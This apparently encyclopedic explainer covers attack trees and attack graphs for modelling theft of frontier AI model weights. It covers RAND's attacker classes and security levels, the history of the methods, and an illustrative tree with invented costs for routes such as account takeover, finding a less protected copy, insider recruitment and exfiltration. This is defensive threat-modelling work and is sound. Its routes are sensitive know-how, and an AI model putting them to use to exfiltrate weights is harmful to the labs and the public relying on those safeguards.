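# Attack trees and attack graphs for theft of frontier model weights

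## Model weights, their attackers, and what a tree or graph shows

Attack trees and attack graphs are diagrams that security analysts use to work out how an intruder could reach something valuable. An attack tree, usually drawn by hand, starts from the intruder's goal and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. An attack graph starts from data about real machines, accounts and permissions, and a program computes the routes through them. Both methods date back to the 1990s, and neither is specific to AI. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) uses a physical safe as its first example. The thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later.

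The asset at risk is the weights of a frontier model, an AI model at least as capable as any other of its time.

### What weights are, and why a copy is worth stealing

A large language model consists of an architecture, which fixes how the parts of the network connect, and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. Security writing counts the network's biases as weights too. The weights are stored in files as very large matrices. The developer runs the model by loading these files onto specialised chips and passing the input through the network, and anyone else who has the files and the chips can do the same.

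Producing the weights is the expensive part. RAND, an American research institute whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These prices are for 2024 models, but the gap between training and running costs is what makes theft attractive.

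In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, whereas a frontier model's weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". The method may be worth more in the long run, since it carries over to later models. It is also much harder to guard, because it can leak in a conversation, while weights have to leave as a file.

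The developer also loses control over how the weights are used. The NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, observed that people can run openly released weights on their own or rented computers, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. The same is true of stolen weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) added that whoever takes the weights can remove the safety training. The developer cannot recall the weights either. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

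The size of model weights helps the defender. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and RAND estimated that frontier models had already reached terabytes and would keep growing. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights. The defender can look for a transfer of that size and slow it down.

The other property is that the model is in constant use online. Developers sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests over the internet, and the machines that answer those requests have to hold the weights. Developers therefore can't use the obvious protection of keeping the files on a network with no outside connection. Even RAND's strictest benchmark requires complete isolation "except for production use". But most users never need to read the weights, so a developer can put an interface between users and the weights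 that passes requests and replies but makes copying hard. A good tree or graph has to separate permission to query a model from permission to read its files.

### Where the copies are

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model:

- Training, where the weights are still changing. Engineers save snapshots along the way so that a crash does not cost them the whole run, and each snapshot is another copy.
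- Research on large models that have already gone through training, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). RAND leaves research on small models aside.
- Internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use the model.
- Public API deployment, which includes answering customers, sometimes reporting how likely the model found each token, and letting customers fine-tune.
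- On-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model independently. The developer then depends on that organization's buildings, network and staff.

An attacker needs to steal only one copy of the weights. RAND gives the example of a system with comprehensive security where the thief instead takes a second, less secure copy. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to pull them back into data centers. RAND calls for keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems from its second security level up, and considers this a prerequisite for many other protections. It is also a prerequisite for a complete attack tree or graph, because an analyst will leave out the branch leading to any copy they do not know exists.

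### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources available to an operation. The classes are thresholds along a continuum, and by definition each class can do whatever the classes below it can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
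| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
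| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build | The few operations that the most capable states prioritize most |

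OC3 is unusual because it puts ten professional hackers in the same class as one disgruntled researcher. RAND grouped them because it judged that a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. In a tree or graph, the hackers begin outside the network, while the researcher begins with several of the steps already done, so an analyst who models OC3 as a single starting point will get one of them wrong.

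Each of RAND's five security levels (SL) answers the class with the same number:

- SL1: the system can likely thwart amateur attempts.
- SL2: it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks of moderate effort or without a particular target.
- SL3: it can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The top cyber-capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year.
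- SL5: a developer could plausibly claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system has all the controls of SL1 and SL2. The wording weakens at SL5, from "can likely thwart" attacks to a plausible claim to thwart them. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relabel SL1 to SL5 as WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a second set they define for algorithmic insights.

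Where the labs stand on this scale is not public. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, offered her impression that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She guessed that the most advanced might be doing some work on SL4 and that a few labs were much further behind.

### How to read a tree

A locked door is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose someone wants to be able to open a neighbour's door without the neighbour finding out. They can pick the lock, or they can take the key, copy it and put it back. (This is a cut-down relative of SaToSS's *How to open a locked door?*, a drawing from a security research group at the University of Luxembourg.)

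```
Open the door unnoticed (OR)
├── Pick the lock
└── Use a copied key (AND)
    ├── Take the key
    ├── Copy it
    └── Put it back
```

Every entry is a node. The goal at the top is the root, and the four entries with nothing below them are the leaves, the steps that the analyst chooses not to break down further. An OR node succeeds if any one of its children does, and an AND node succeeds only if all of them do. A path is a route from a leaf up to the root. If it passes through an AND node, the node's other children must also succeed, so taking the key is not enough to get through the door. This tree contains two complete attacks, one with a single step and one with three.

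Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs*, define an attack tree formally as a triple (N, →, n₀), where N is a finite set of nodes, n₀ is the root, and → is a relation without cycles that links a node to a collection of other nodes. Each link usually stands for one way of achieving the node, and everything in the collection has to succeed. If a node has several links, any one of them is enough. In the example, the root has two links, to {pick the lock} and to {use a copied key}, and the copied key has one link, to {take, copy, put back}. This notation doesn't specify the order of the steps, but the key has to be taken before it can be copied. Some variants therefore add a third kind of node, the sequential AND or SAND, whose children have to happen in a given order.

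An attribute is a value that the analyst attaches to a step. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2*, a chapter of a threat-modelling guide from the American non-profit MITRE, uses a burglar's tree to illustrate four attributes: cost, complexity, likelihood of success and time. Suppose, with invented times, that picking the door's lock takes 15 minutes, while taking the key takes 5, copying it 20 and returning it 5. The three key steps add up to 30 minutes, so a burglar in a hurry picks the lock. A burglar who has never held a lockpick copies the key instead. RAND's classes are useful here because the easiest attack depends on the attacker. For example, an OC3 operation can afford a path that costs $50,000, but an OC2 operation cannot.

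### How a graph differs

In the definition that Konsta and colleagues use, an attack graph has a set of states S, a relation → linking each state to those that can follow it, a set of initial states S₀ and a set of success states Sₛ. A state describes the situation at one moment, including what the attacker controls. An attack is any sequence of permitted moves from a state in S₀ to one in Sₛ. Their example is a small network in which a switch connects the internet to a workstation and a printer. Malicious code exploits one vulnerability to reach a second state, then another to gain full control. For weight theft, the success states would be those in which the attacker holds a usable copy. S₀ would depend on the attacker, since an outsider starts with only an internet connection and an insider starts with a working account.

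An attack tree has one goal and no loops, whereas an attack graph can have several goals and can contain loops, for instance when an attacker keeps retrying a step that fails. Graphs also show the preconditions for each step, which trees tend to leave out on the assumption that they are already met.

The bigger difference is where the content comes from. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense builds its example tree around an attacker who wants the location data of people using a fictitious medical device. The team starts from that goal, talks to colleagues, reads academic papers and blog posts, watches conference talks, and lists every way in it can think of. It then links each idea to particular components of the device and to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The resulting tree depends on what the team knows and can think of. Konsta and colleagues call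 manual construction tedious, error-prone and non-exhaustive, particularly for large systems. A program can apply the same check to thousands of permissions.

But a program can build a graph only from its input, and a network scan doesn't record physical or human weaknesses, which a tree can include alongside technical ones. Physical and human weaknesses matter a good deal for model weights, since RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery and armed break-in. A graph can therefore include everything in its data and still leave out the route that a foreign intelligence service would try first.

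Attack trees are usually drawn by hand and attack graphs computed, but there are exceptions. Konsta and colleagues reviewed 20 papers on automatic generation, and some of these describe methods that produce trees, including trees from models of locations and people as well as machines. Some methods translate a description of the system directly into a tree or graph, some analyze the description first and build from the findings, and some match it against databases of known vulnerabilities. All of them need the description, so automation saves the labour of finding the routes, but somebody still has to get the facts about the system right.

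### What has to hold before anyone relies on one

The most basic question about a tree or graph is whether it contains the paths that attackers use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense distinguishes theory (what could happen) from evidence (what attackers have done elsewhere). It recommends using both, because brainstorming reveals attacks that nobody has seen yet and incident reports reveal those that the brainstormers missed. Neither theory nor evidence is complete for highly resourced states, the attackers that matter most here. RAND assumes that there are ways into a system that security experts do not yet know about, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by such states had never become public.

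A diagram with the right paths can still mislead if its numbers are wrong. These numbers often come from expert judgment, and RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. Cost estimates for OC4 and OC5 attackers can also be misleading. An analyst may enter the market price of an unknown software flaw, say $500,000, when a state that already has a stock of such flaws pays far less for each additional use.

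An attack tree or graph can become outdated as the system changes. The UK Cabinet Office, which has government teams draw attack trees in workshops, advises them to do so at the design stage and then to continue threat modelling as an ongoing process. An AI lab has good reason to do the same, because each new snapshot, cloud region or on-premises customer creates another copy of the weights that the existing tree doesn't cover.

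## The attack tree of the 1990s, applied to weight theft

### From failing parts to attackers

Attack trees come from safety engineering. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 for a US Air Force study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system, and by the mid-1970s aircraft makers and nuclear regulators were using it too. An engineer writes an unwanted event at the top, asks what could cause it, and works down to individual component failures. Besides AND and OR gates, Konsta and colleagues list two other common types. One needs at least k of its N inputs, and the other, an "inhibit" gate, passes an event on only while a stated condition holds. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of methods that combine fault trees and attack trees, shows one of each side by side. Both refine one top event through AND and OR gates, but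 the leaves of the fault tree are component failures and those of the attack tree are attack steps.

Jonathan Weiss, also of Bell Laboratories, applied the diagram to security in a 1991 paper in NIST's *Proceedings of the 14th National Computer Security Conference*. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), which surveys more than 30 graphical techniques for modelling attacks, identifies his "threat logic trees" as the first. The root of his example tree is administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Weiss also gave a simple method for calculating with such a tree, in which every leaf gets a value and the values are combined at each node up to the root.

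Edward Amoroso described very similar "threat trees" in a 1994 textbook. Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* lists the book among the better-known early attempts to structure threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance what could go wrong with a system. Amoroso first met the idea on a project with colleagues from the defense and intelligence communities, according to *Attack Tree Origins*, a short history by Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software.

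*Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) makes that connection explicit. It reported the results of a working group sponsored by the National Security Agency (NSA). Two of its four authors worked for the NSA, a third worked for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the fourth was the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Amenaza Technologies infers that the intelligence agencies had been working on attack trees for some time, since classified research usually takes a while to come out. This is plausible, but nobody has published that earlier work.

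Salter and colleagues first describe each adversary by its resources, access and tolerance for risk. They then look for vulnerabilities throughout the system's life cycle and match them to the adversaries. A vulnerability needs a countermeasure only if some adversary has both the means and the motive to exploit it.

Kordy and colleagues credit this paper, presented in September 1998, with the first use of the name "attack trees". The name is probably older, since Schneier (1998) used it throughout *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a patent filed in December 1996 and granted in December 1998.

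### What changes when an opponent chooses

In the patent, Schneier treated safety and reliability as security "with entropy as the attacker", and claimed that the analysis can work in exactly the same way. He was right about the tree's AND and OR gates, but the numbers need more care because attackers, unlike accidents, choose where to strike.

Suppose a machine stops if either of two parts fails, and each part independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that the machine stops that year is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001, or 1.99%, and improving either part lowers it. Now suppose a burglar can get in through a door that would cost $10,000 to force or a window that would cost $30,000. He would choose the door, so making the window ten times as expensive to force would change nothing.

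An OR node in an attack tree therefore usually takes the value of the child that is best for the attacker, such as the lowest cost. In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) describe the same convention for the chance of success, where analysts take the highest value. They object that the diagram doesn't show the assumption behind this convention, that the attacker picks the best option, so readers have to know it already.

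Redundancy can also protect less against an opponent. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time, independently, both are down together about one time in 10,000. But a saboteur who has disabled the first pump will go on to the second, and may use the same method. Past attacks are also a weaker guide to future ones than a valve's failure record is to its future failures, because attackers change their methods once a defense starts to work.

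Accidents still belong in the analysis, since an attacker can wait for one. Schneier gives the example of a bank theft that works only if there happens to be a fire.

### Schneier's procedure

Schneier's article *Attack Trees* brought the method to a general audience of programmers in December 1999. The analyst first chooses a goal, and each goal gets its own tree. For PGP, an e-mail encryption program, reading someone's message and forging their signature are separate goals, although their trees may share branches.

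In the safe example, learning the combination is one of the four ways in, and it breaks down into two options. The thief can find the combination written down or get it from someone who knows it. The second option includes threats, bribery and eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the thief has to be listening and the owner has to say the combination aloud.

The analyst then gives each leaf a value, most simply "possible" or "impossible". In the patent's example, the analyst marks a written-down combination as impossible because the procedures manual forbids it, then changes the value to possible after interviews reveal that some staff keep the combination in their desks. For a weight store, the analyst would ask researchers where they put their snapshots as well as read the storage policy.

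Each parent node then gets its value from its children. "Possible" and "impossible" follow directly from the AND and OR rules. With costs, an OR node takes the cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum. Schneier's example uses invented prices. Bribery costs $20,000, eavesdropping $60,000 and finding the combination written down $75,000, so learning the combination costs $20,000. The other ways to open the safe are picking the lock for $30,000, cutting it open for $10,000 and arranging a bad installation for $100,000, so the root's cost is $10,000.

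In the last step, the analyst prunes the tree to fit a particular attacker. If the safe's contents are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore attacks that cost that much or more, such as the bad installation. The analyst can also prune by what attackers are willing to do. Organized criminals will risk prison, while graduate students testing a system for fun usually won't bribe anyone. Schneier also combines filters, finding that the cheapest attack for a thief without special equipment is the $20,000 bribe. Raising the pay of the person who knows the combination might increase the bribe to $80,000, and this thief's cheapest attack would then cost $60,000. But a thief with cutting equipment could still open the safe for $10,000.

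Schneier claimed that analysts could use a tree to list a system's security assumptions, rank attacks, and recalculate when somebody discovers a new weakness. He also said that the places people think of as vulnerable usually aren't. PGP users argued over whether to use 1024-bit or 2048-bit keys, though recording someone's keystrokes or tampering with the program on their disk was far easier than breaking either key. Similarly, a longer key for encrypted weight files doesn't stop an attacker who controls an account with permission to decrypt them.

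The article reports no trial of the method, and Schneier warns that the values in the safe tree are only illustrations. The PGP argument is persuasive without numbers because it needs only a list of the alternatives, which the analyst has to make to build a tree.

Schneier's claim about reuse is weaker. He expected analysts to build libraries of trees for common programs and locks, so that someone who used PGP in a larger system would need only the value at the root of the PGP tree. But the root value of his own tree for opening a safe is $10,000 or $20,000 depending on the thief's equipment, so anyone who reuses that value also accepts an assumption about the attacker. Shostack (2014) is more cautious, warning in the textbook *Threat Modeling* that creating trees for general use is challenging even for security experts. A lab could reasonably reuse one subtree for a storage service that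 holds several copies of its weights, but a general tree for weight theft would not fit any particular lab very well.

### The reference tree

The same steps give a small tree for weight theft. The goal is a usable copy of the weights. The attacker has to reach a readable copy and then get it out. In this tree, they can take over a staff account and extend its permissions to the main weight store, use such an account to reach a second, less protected copy, or recruit an insider who can already read the weights.

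The figures are attacker costs in thousands of dollars. **They are invented**, and nobody should read them as estimates for any real lab.

```
Obtain a usable copy of the weights (AND)
├── Reach a readable copy (OR)
│   ├── Read the main weight store (AND)
│   │   ├── a. Compromise a staff account              50
│   │   └── b. Extend its permissions to the store    300
│   ├── Read another copy (AND)
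│   │   ├── a. Compromise a staff account              50
│   │   └── d. Find a less protected second copy      100
│   └── c. Recruit an insider who can read them       900
└── e. Move the data out                              200
```

Leaf a appears twice but represents a single step. The cost calculation here is still correct, but the repetition complicates calculations with probabilities.

As a formula, the attack succeeds if

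e ∧ ((a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ d) ∨ c)

is true, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Oliveira and colleagues call such a formula the tree's structure function. Five leaves allow 32 combinations of steps, and 11 of them make this formula true. Most of the 11 contain steps that the attacker doesn't need. For example, {a, b, d, e} succeeds, but so does the same set without b. A minimal attack is one that fails if the attacker leaves out any step, and there are three:

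| Minimal attack | What the attacker does | Cost ($ thousand) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a, d, e} | Takes over an account, reads a second copy, moves it out | 50 + 100 + 200 = 350 |
| {a, b, e} | Takes over an account, extends its permissions, moves the weights out | 50 + 300 + 200 = 550 |
| {c, e} | Recruits an insider, moves the weights out | 900 + 200 = 1,100 |

Working up the tree gives the same minimum. The two account routes cost 350 and 150 before the data is moved out, and the insider costs 900. The OR node takes the lowest value, 150, and the root adds 200 for moving the data out, for a total of 350.

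RAND's budget ceilings then prune the tree for each class of attacker. An OC2 operation ($10,000) can't afford any of the three attacks. An OC3 operation ($1 million) can afford either account route but not the insider, and an OC4 operation ($10 million) can afford all three.

The same figures give different results for the insiders in OC3. For an employee who can already read the weights, leaf c costs nothing, which leaves only the 200 for e. For an employee with an ordinary staff account, leaf a costs nothing and the cheapest route costs 300. Using a single cost for e is also questionable, because an employee who handles large files every day may find it easier to move the data out than a stranger on a hijacked account. If the difference matters, e should be split into two leaves.

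The prices are invented, so it matters which of them affect the ranking. Both account routes include a and e, so the route through the second copy is cheaper as long as d costs less than b. The insider route becomes the cheapest only if c falls below 150, the combined cost of a and d. A team could settle both points without agreeing on a price for moving the data out, but it would need that price to decide whether a given attacker can afford the theft.

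### Where analysts' trees differ

The 1990s papers contain little advice on how to draw a tree. Shostack complained in 2014 that the paper by Salter and colleagues gives little guidance on how to create or evaluate one. In 2025, Oliveira and colleagues still listed the lack of guidance on breaking down a goal among the method's main shortcomings. Two competent teams can therefore produce different trees from the same goal.

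Some of the differences are harmless. Another analyst might put the account first and then branch:

e ∧ (c ∨ (a ∧ (b ∨ d)))

This tree has a different shape, and leaf a appears only once, but the three minimal attacks and their costs are the same. Under one common definition, which Oliveira and colleagues describe, a tree's meaning is its set of minimal attacks, so the two trees are equivalent. Teams comparing their trees should check the minimal attacks before they debate differences in shape.

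Shostack's instructions have six steps: decide on a representation, create the root, create the nodes below it, consider completeness, prune, and check the presentation. He recommends using an attacker's goal or a high-impact action as the root. The wording of the root affects which attacks the tree covers. If the root is "Obtain a usable copy", the team has to consider decryption keys, and arguably the model's architecture and the chips to run it, all of which the reference tree takes for granted. "Get the weight files past the network boundary" is easier to monitor, but would leave out a thief who carries a drive out of the building.

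Shostack offers several ready-made structures for the first level of branches, and each helps a team find different attacks. One divides attacks into physical access, subverting software and subverting a person. In the reference tree, a, b and d fall under software and c falls under people. Nothing falls under physical access, so the team should ask about stolen hardware. Another structure follows a product through design, production, distribution, use and discard. For weights, a team using it would consider training snapshots, copies shipped to on-premises customers and disks that the lab has thrown away. The reference tree covers those disks only if leaf d is read broadly.

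Shostack also advises analysts to use OR trees, in which every branch is an alternative. They are easier to read, but stealing weights takes both access to them and a way to copy them out, and an OR tree would not show that both are required.

#### How far to break a step down

Kordy and colleagues describe refining a tree for as long as new nodes add useful information, ending at basic actions that people can easily understand and put a value on. For weight theft, a workable test is whether splitting a step would separate attackers or defenses that are grouped together in the tree. By this test, moving the data out should be more than one leaf, because sending terabytes over a network and removing a disk by hand require different defenses. It is a single leaf in the reference tree only to keep the tree small.

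Splitting a step can also change the result. Suppose the team prices leaf a at 50, then realizes there are two ways to do it, one at 50 and another at 30. The root's price falls from 350 to 330. If the team instead finds that a requires a second step nobody had counted, the root's price rises. The price of a coarse leaf depends on which method the analyst had in mind, and another team member may have been thinking of a different one.

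A leaf's label must also match its price. Oliveira and colleagues found published trees in which some nodes were actions, some were conditions and some were objects, such as "Database" and "Workstation". Leaf d has a milder version of this problem. Its label mentions only finding a second copy, but its price of 100 has to cover reading the copy too, or the attack is incomplete. Shostack recommends active labels that all take the same form. He also warns about outlines that put "and" or "or" beside each line, because a reader can't tell whether the word links a step to its neighbours or to the steps beneath it. The reference tree therefore puts the word on the parent.

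#### When to stop

Shostack suggests asking of each node whether it could happen another way. A team can then compare the tree with the published literature, a library of known attacks, or STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat such as spoofing and tampering. These checks find omissions but can't show that none remain, because the team can't know how many nodes a branch should have. A team listing ways to open a safe without the combination, for example, may never think of freezing the metal with liquid nitrogen and hitting it with a hammer.

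In his patent, Schneier proposed representing this doubt as a leaf for unknown attacks. The leaf can go only under an OR node, and its cost rises with the time the analyst has spent looking for attacks. If a team added such a leaf at a cost of 100 beside the routes to a readable copy, the root cost of the reference tree would fall from 350 to 300. The leaf shows that the tree may be incomplete, but it also makes the root cost depend on how thorough the team believes it has been, so it is better to report the root cost both with and without the leaf.

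When a control blocks an attack, Shostack advises marking the node but leaving it in the tree, so that later readers can see that somebody considered it. He also suggests testing whether the attack really is impossible. A lab that deletes its second copies should still keep leaf d, since the next training run may create another copy.

Attack trees also reveal attacks that the team can't do anything about. Shostack's example is an attacker who chills a computer's memory chips and removes them, which a company that writes word processors may reasonably treat as someone else's problem. An AI lab has less justification for doing so, because a state-backed attacker can exploit a flaw regardless of who is responsible for it. The lab can't fix a chip maker's flaws, but it chooses its suppliers and decides which machines hold the weights.

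#### Who should be in the room

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier tells the analyst to draft a tree, give it to someone else to extend, and repeat this over several months if necessary. Different specialists can also work on different branches. For weight theft, the team would need the engineers who run the storage and the account system, researchers who know where the snapshots go, and the people responsible for buildings and staff vetting. None of them is likely to know all five leaves well.

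Large groups are better at collecting attacks than at arranging them. Shostack describes the team that built the largest public set of threat trees, which covers US elections. The team gathered a very large number of issues from the literature, brainstorming and its own research, and divided them into broad sets. It then tried to sort the sets into a tree in a facilitated group session, but this failed and individuals did the sorting instead. Shostack concludes that arranging a tree may take one person or a very close-knit team, and he warns against building trees by consensus. This is a single case, but it is sensible to ask many people for attacks, have one or two people draw the tree, and then send it back to the specialists to find what is missing.

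A finished attack tree for a real lab would be useful to a thief, so the lab may not want every contributor to see all of it. Schneier pointed out that an analyst can work on one branch knowing only the value at the top of each of the others. But then only the small group with the full tree can notice that two branches depend on the same staff account.

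## Attack graphs generated from network data, 1998 to 2006

The reference tree has five leaves, and one person can draw it in an afternoon. A network of 100 machines has 9,900 ordered pairs. Each pair may give an intruder a next step, depending on the firewall rules, the software on the receiving machine and the accounts it accepts. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) reproduces a hand-drawn attack graph from a red team (security staff who play the attacker) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The graph filled a whiteboard from floor to ceiling and wall to wall.

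Scanning programs in the 1990s already checked each machine for known flaws and weak settings, and gave the administrator a list of problems to fix. They did not show how an attacker could combine a minor flaw on a web server with another on a file server to make a route through the network.

Trees can't contain loops, which is a problem when modeling attacks on networks too. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Phillips and Swiler (1998) pointed out that an intruder may start on one machine, hop to two others, and return to the first with higher privileges. They added that fault trees can't represent repeated attempts, timing or access controls.

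### Sandia's proposal

Phillips and Swiler, who also worked at Sandia, proposed that a program should build the graph from three inputs:

- Attack templates describe generic steps and the conditions for each, such as a particular version of an operating system.
- A configuration file lists the machines, their software and users, and the links between them.
- An attacker profile records what the attacker has at the start, such as tools, skill, money or physical access to a machine.

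Each node is a stage of an attack, recording which machines the attacker has reached, with what privileges, and what they have changed. Each edge is one action. The program can work backwards from the goal, finding templates that end in it and adding nodes for whatever those templates require, until it reaches something the attacker already has. In the paper's example, the attacker wants a user account on machine M and has physical access only to machine B. The program finds a route through B, because M accepts logins from B's users. It also finds a route that begins with physical access to M, which it marks as unreachable for this attacker.

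Every edge has a weight, which can be a cost, a time or a probability of success, and which depends on the attacker profile. Phillips and Swiler suggested getting these numbers from experts, attack statistics and experiments. Costs along a path add up, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the attack with the lowest total cost. Probabilities multiply, so the program replaces each probability p with −log p, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, a route with two independent steps that each succeed half the time has length 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, and a route with a single step that succeeds 20% of the time has length 1.61. The two-step route is shorter and has the higher chance of success, 25%.

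Phillips and Swiler wanted all the paths within a chosen margin of the best one, because they did not fully trust the edge weights and because steps that recur in many of these paths are probably weak points. In the reference tree, a margin of $200,000 would include both account routes, which share the staff account and the transfer out.

Phillips and Swiler had proposed a method but had no working tool. They had written templates for several classes of attack, but had not generated a graph of realistic size or settled how to match templates to configurations. French experiments they cite had already given some reason to worry about size. The researchers used a related "privilege graph" built from 13 Unix flaws, and could not always compute the average effort an attacker would need, even for fairly small graphs.

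### One node for every state of the network

Sheyner, Wing and their colleagues generated attack graphs with a model checker, a program that takes a formal description of a system and searches for ways it could violate a stated property. The property was that the attacker never achieves the goal, for example "the intruder never gets administrator rights on the database machine". An ordinary model checker stops at one violation, but theirs returned all of them, and together these form the attack graph.

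In this approach, a node describes everything in the model at one moment: the attacker's knowledge and privileges, whether an alarm has sounded, and the condition of every machine and link. Sheyner and Wing demonstrate it on a network with a public web server, two internal machines and an outside attacker who has five possible actions. The shortest attack takes four steps. The attacker takes over the web server, scans the internal network from there, gets a user account on the database machine, and raises it to administrator. The intrusion detection system, which monitors traffic for suspicious activity, would detect the third step. But the graph contains a longer attack through the other internal machine, on a link that the system does not monitor.

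The same method can test a network change before anyone makes it. On a testbed of five hosts plus the attacker's machine, the first graph had 19 nodes, 28 edges and 20 paths to the target. Adding one firewall rule reduced the paths to two, and adding a second removed them all. The toolkit can also look for a small set of actions whose removal blocks every attack.

Sheyner and Wing say that the method misses no attack, but this holds only for attacks that the model's actions and data allow. The drawback is the number of states. Suppose the attacker can have no access, user access or administrator access on each machine, and nothing else about the network varies. Each extra machine then triples the number of possible states, but adds only two yes-or-no facts (whether the attacker has user access and whether they have administrator access).

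| Machines | Possible states | Yes-or-no facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 243 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 20 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 40 |

Real models also record services, links and trust between machines. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a run of the model checker on five hosts and eight exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of a flaw. The model had 229 yes-or-no facts, which allow about 10⁶⁹ combinations. Most combinations can't arise or don't lead to the goal, so the finished graph had only 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, but the run still took two hours. By 2004, Sheyner and Wing could produce graphs with over 300 nodes and 3,000 edges from 30 actions in a few minutes. This is fast enough to be useful, but nobody can read a graph with 3,000 edges, and Sheyner and Wing considered automated analysis essential at that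 size.

### Assuming that attackers never lose ground

Ammann and colleagues avoided state explosion by assuming that attacks are monotonic, meaning that no action by the attacker interferes with another. The attacker never loses a privilege, and once the conditions for an exploit hold, they continue to hold. In their model, an exploit also can't require that something be absent.

The program now keeps one node for each fact, such as "the attacker has administrator access on host 2", instead of one for every state. It starts with the facts that are true at the outset. In each round, it applies every exploit whose conditions are met and marks the results as true. Since no fact ever becomes false again, each round either adds a fact or ends the search. For the 20 machines in the table above, the search would take at most 40 rounds, compared with 3.5 billion possible states. The running time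 grows at most in proportion to the number of exploits times the square of the number of facts.

The rounds also leave out the order of independent steps. If an attacker can take over two machines in either order, a state graph has four states (neither, only the first, only the second, and both), while the monotonic version records two facts. Finding a minimal attack then takes little computation, though finding the one with the fewest steps remains hard. In an example with three hosts, only 8 of the 30 possible exploits contributed to a minimal attack. They formed three such attacks, one of which the intrusion detection system would not detect.

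Some real attacks do break the assumption, and Ammann and colleagues discuss several:

- An attacker who relays traffic through a machine uses up one of its network ports, which is then unavailable for another relay.
- An exploit may crash the service it attacks, so a later step that needs the service fails.
- An exploit may patch the flaw it used, which keeps other attackers out.
- The defenders may catch the attacker and end the operation. The model leaves this out altogether.

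They argue that the first three rarely matter, because a clever attacker can switch one port between two relays, or restart a crashed service after gaining administrator rights. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding exploits from training courses for penetration testers and had found none that fitted the assumption worse than these, though they admit that this is no guarantee. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that monotonic tools cannot represent real-world situations, but it also rejects model checkers because they do not scale. Sheyner and Wing add that the compact graph is harder for people to read and can handle only simple properties.

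The assumption mostly overstates what an attacker can do. Ignoring how one step can undermine later steps can add routes that would fail in practice, but it doesn't remove any route that works, provided that the analyst rewrites any "not" condition as a positive fact. For example, "monitoring is not running" becomes "monitoring is off".

For weight theft, the most serious omission from monotonic graphs is that an attacker who is detected can lose access. Copying terabytes takes time, and a lab that notices the transfer can revoke the account halfway through. In a monotonic graph, the thief never loses the account, so the graph can show that the thief could reach the weights but not whether they would finish copying them.

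### MulVAL and a route to a weight server

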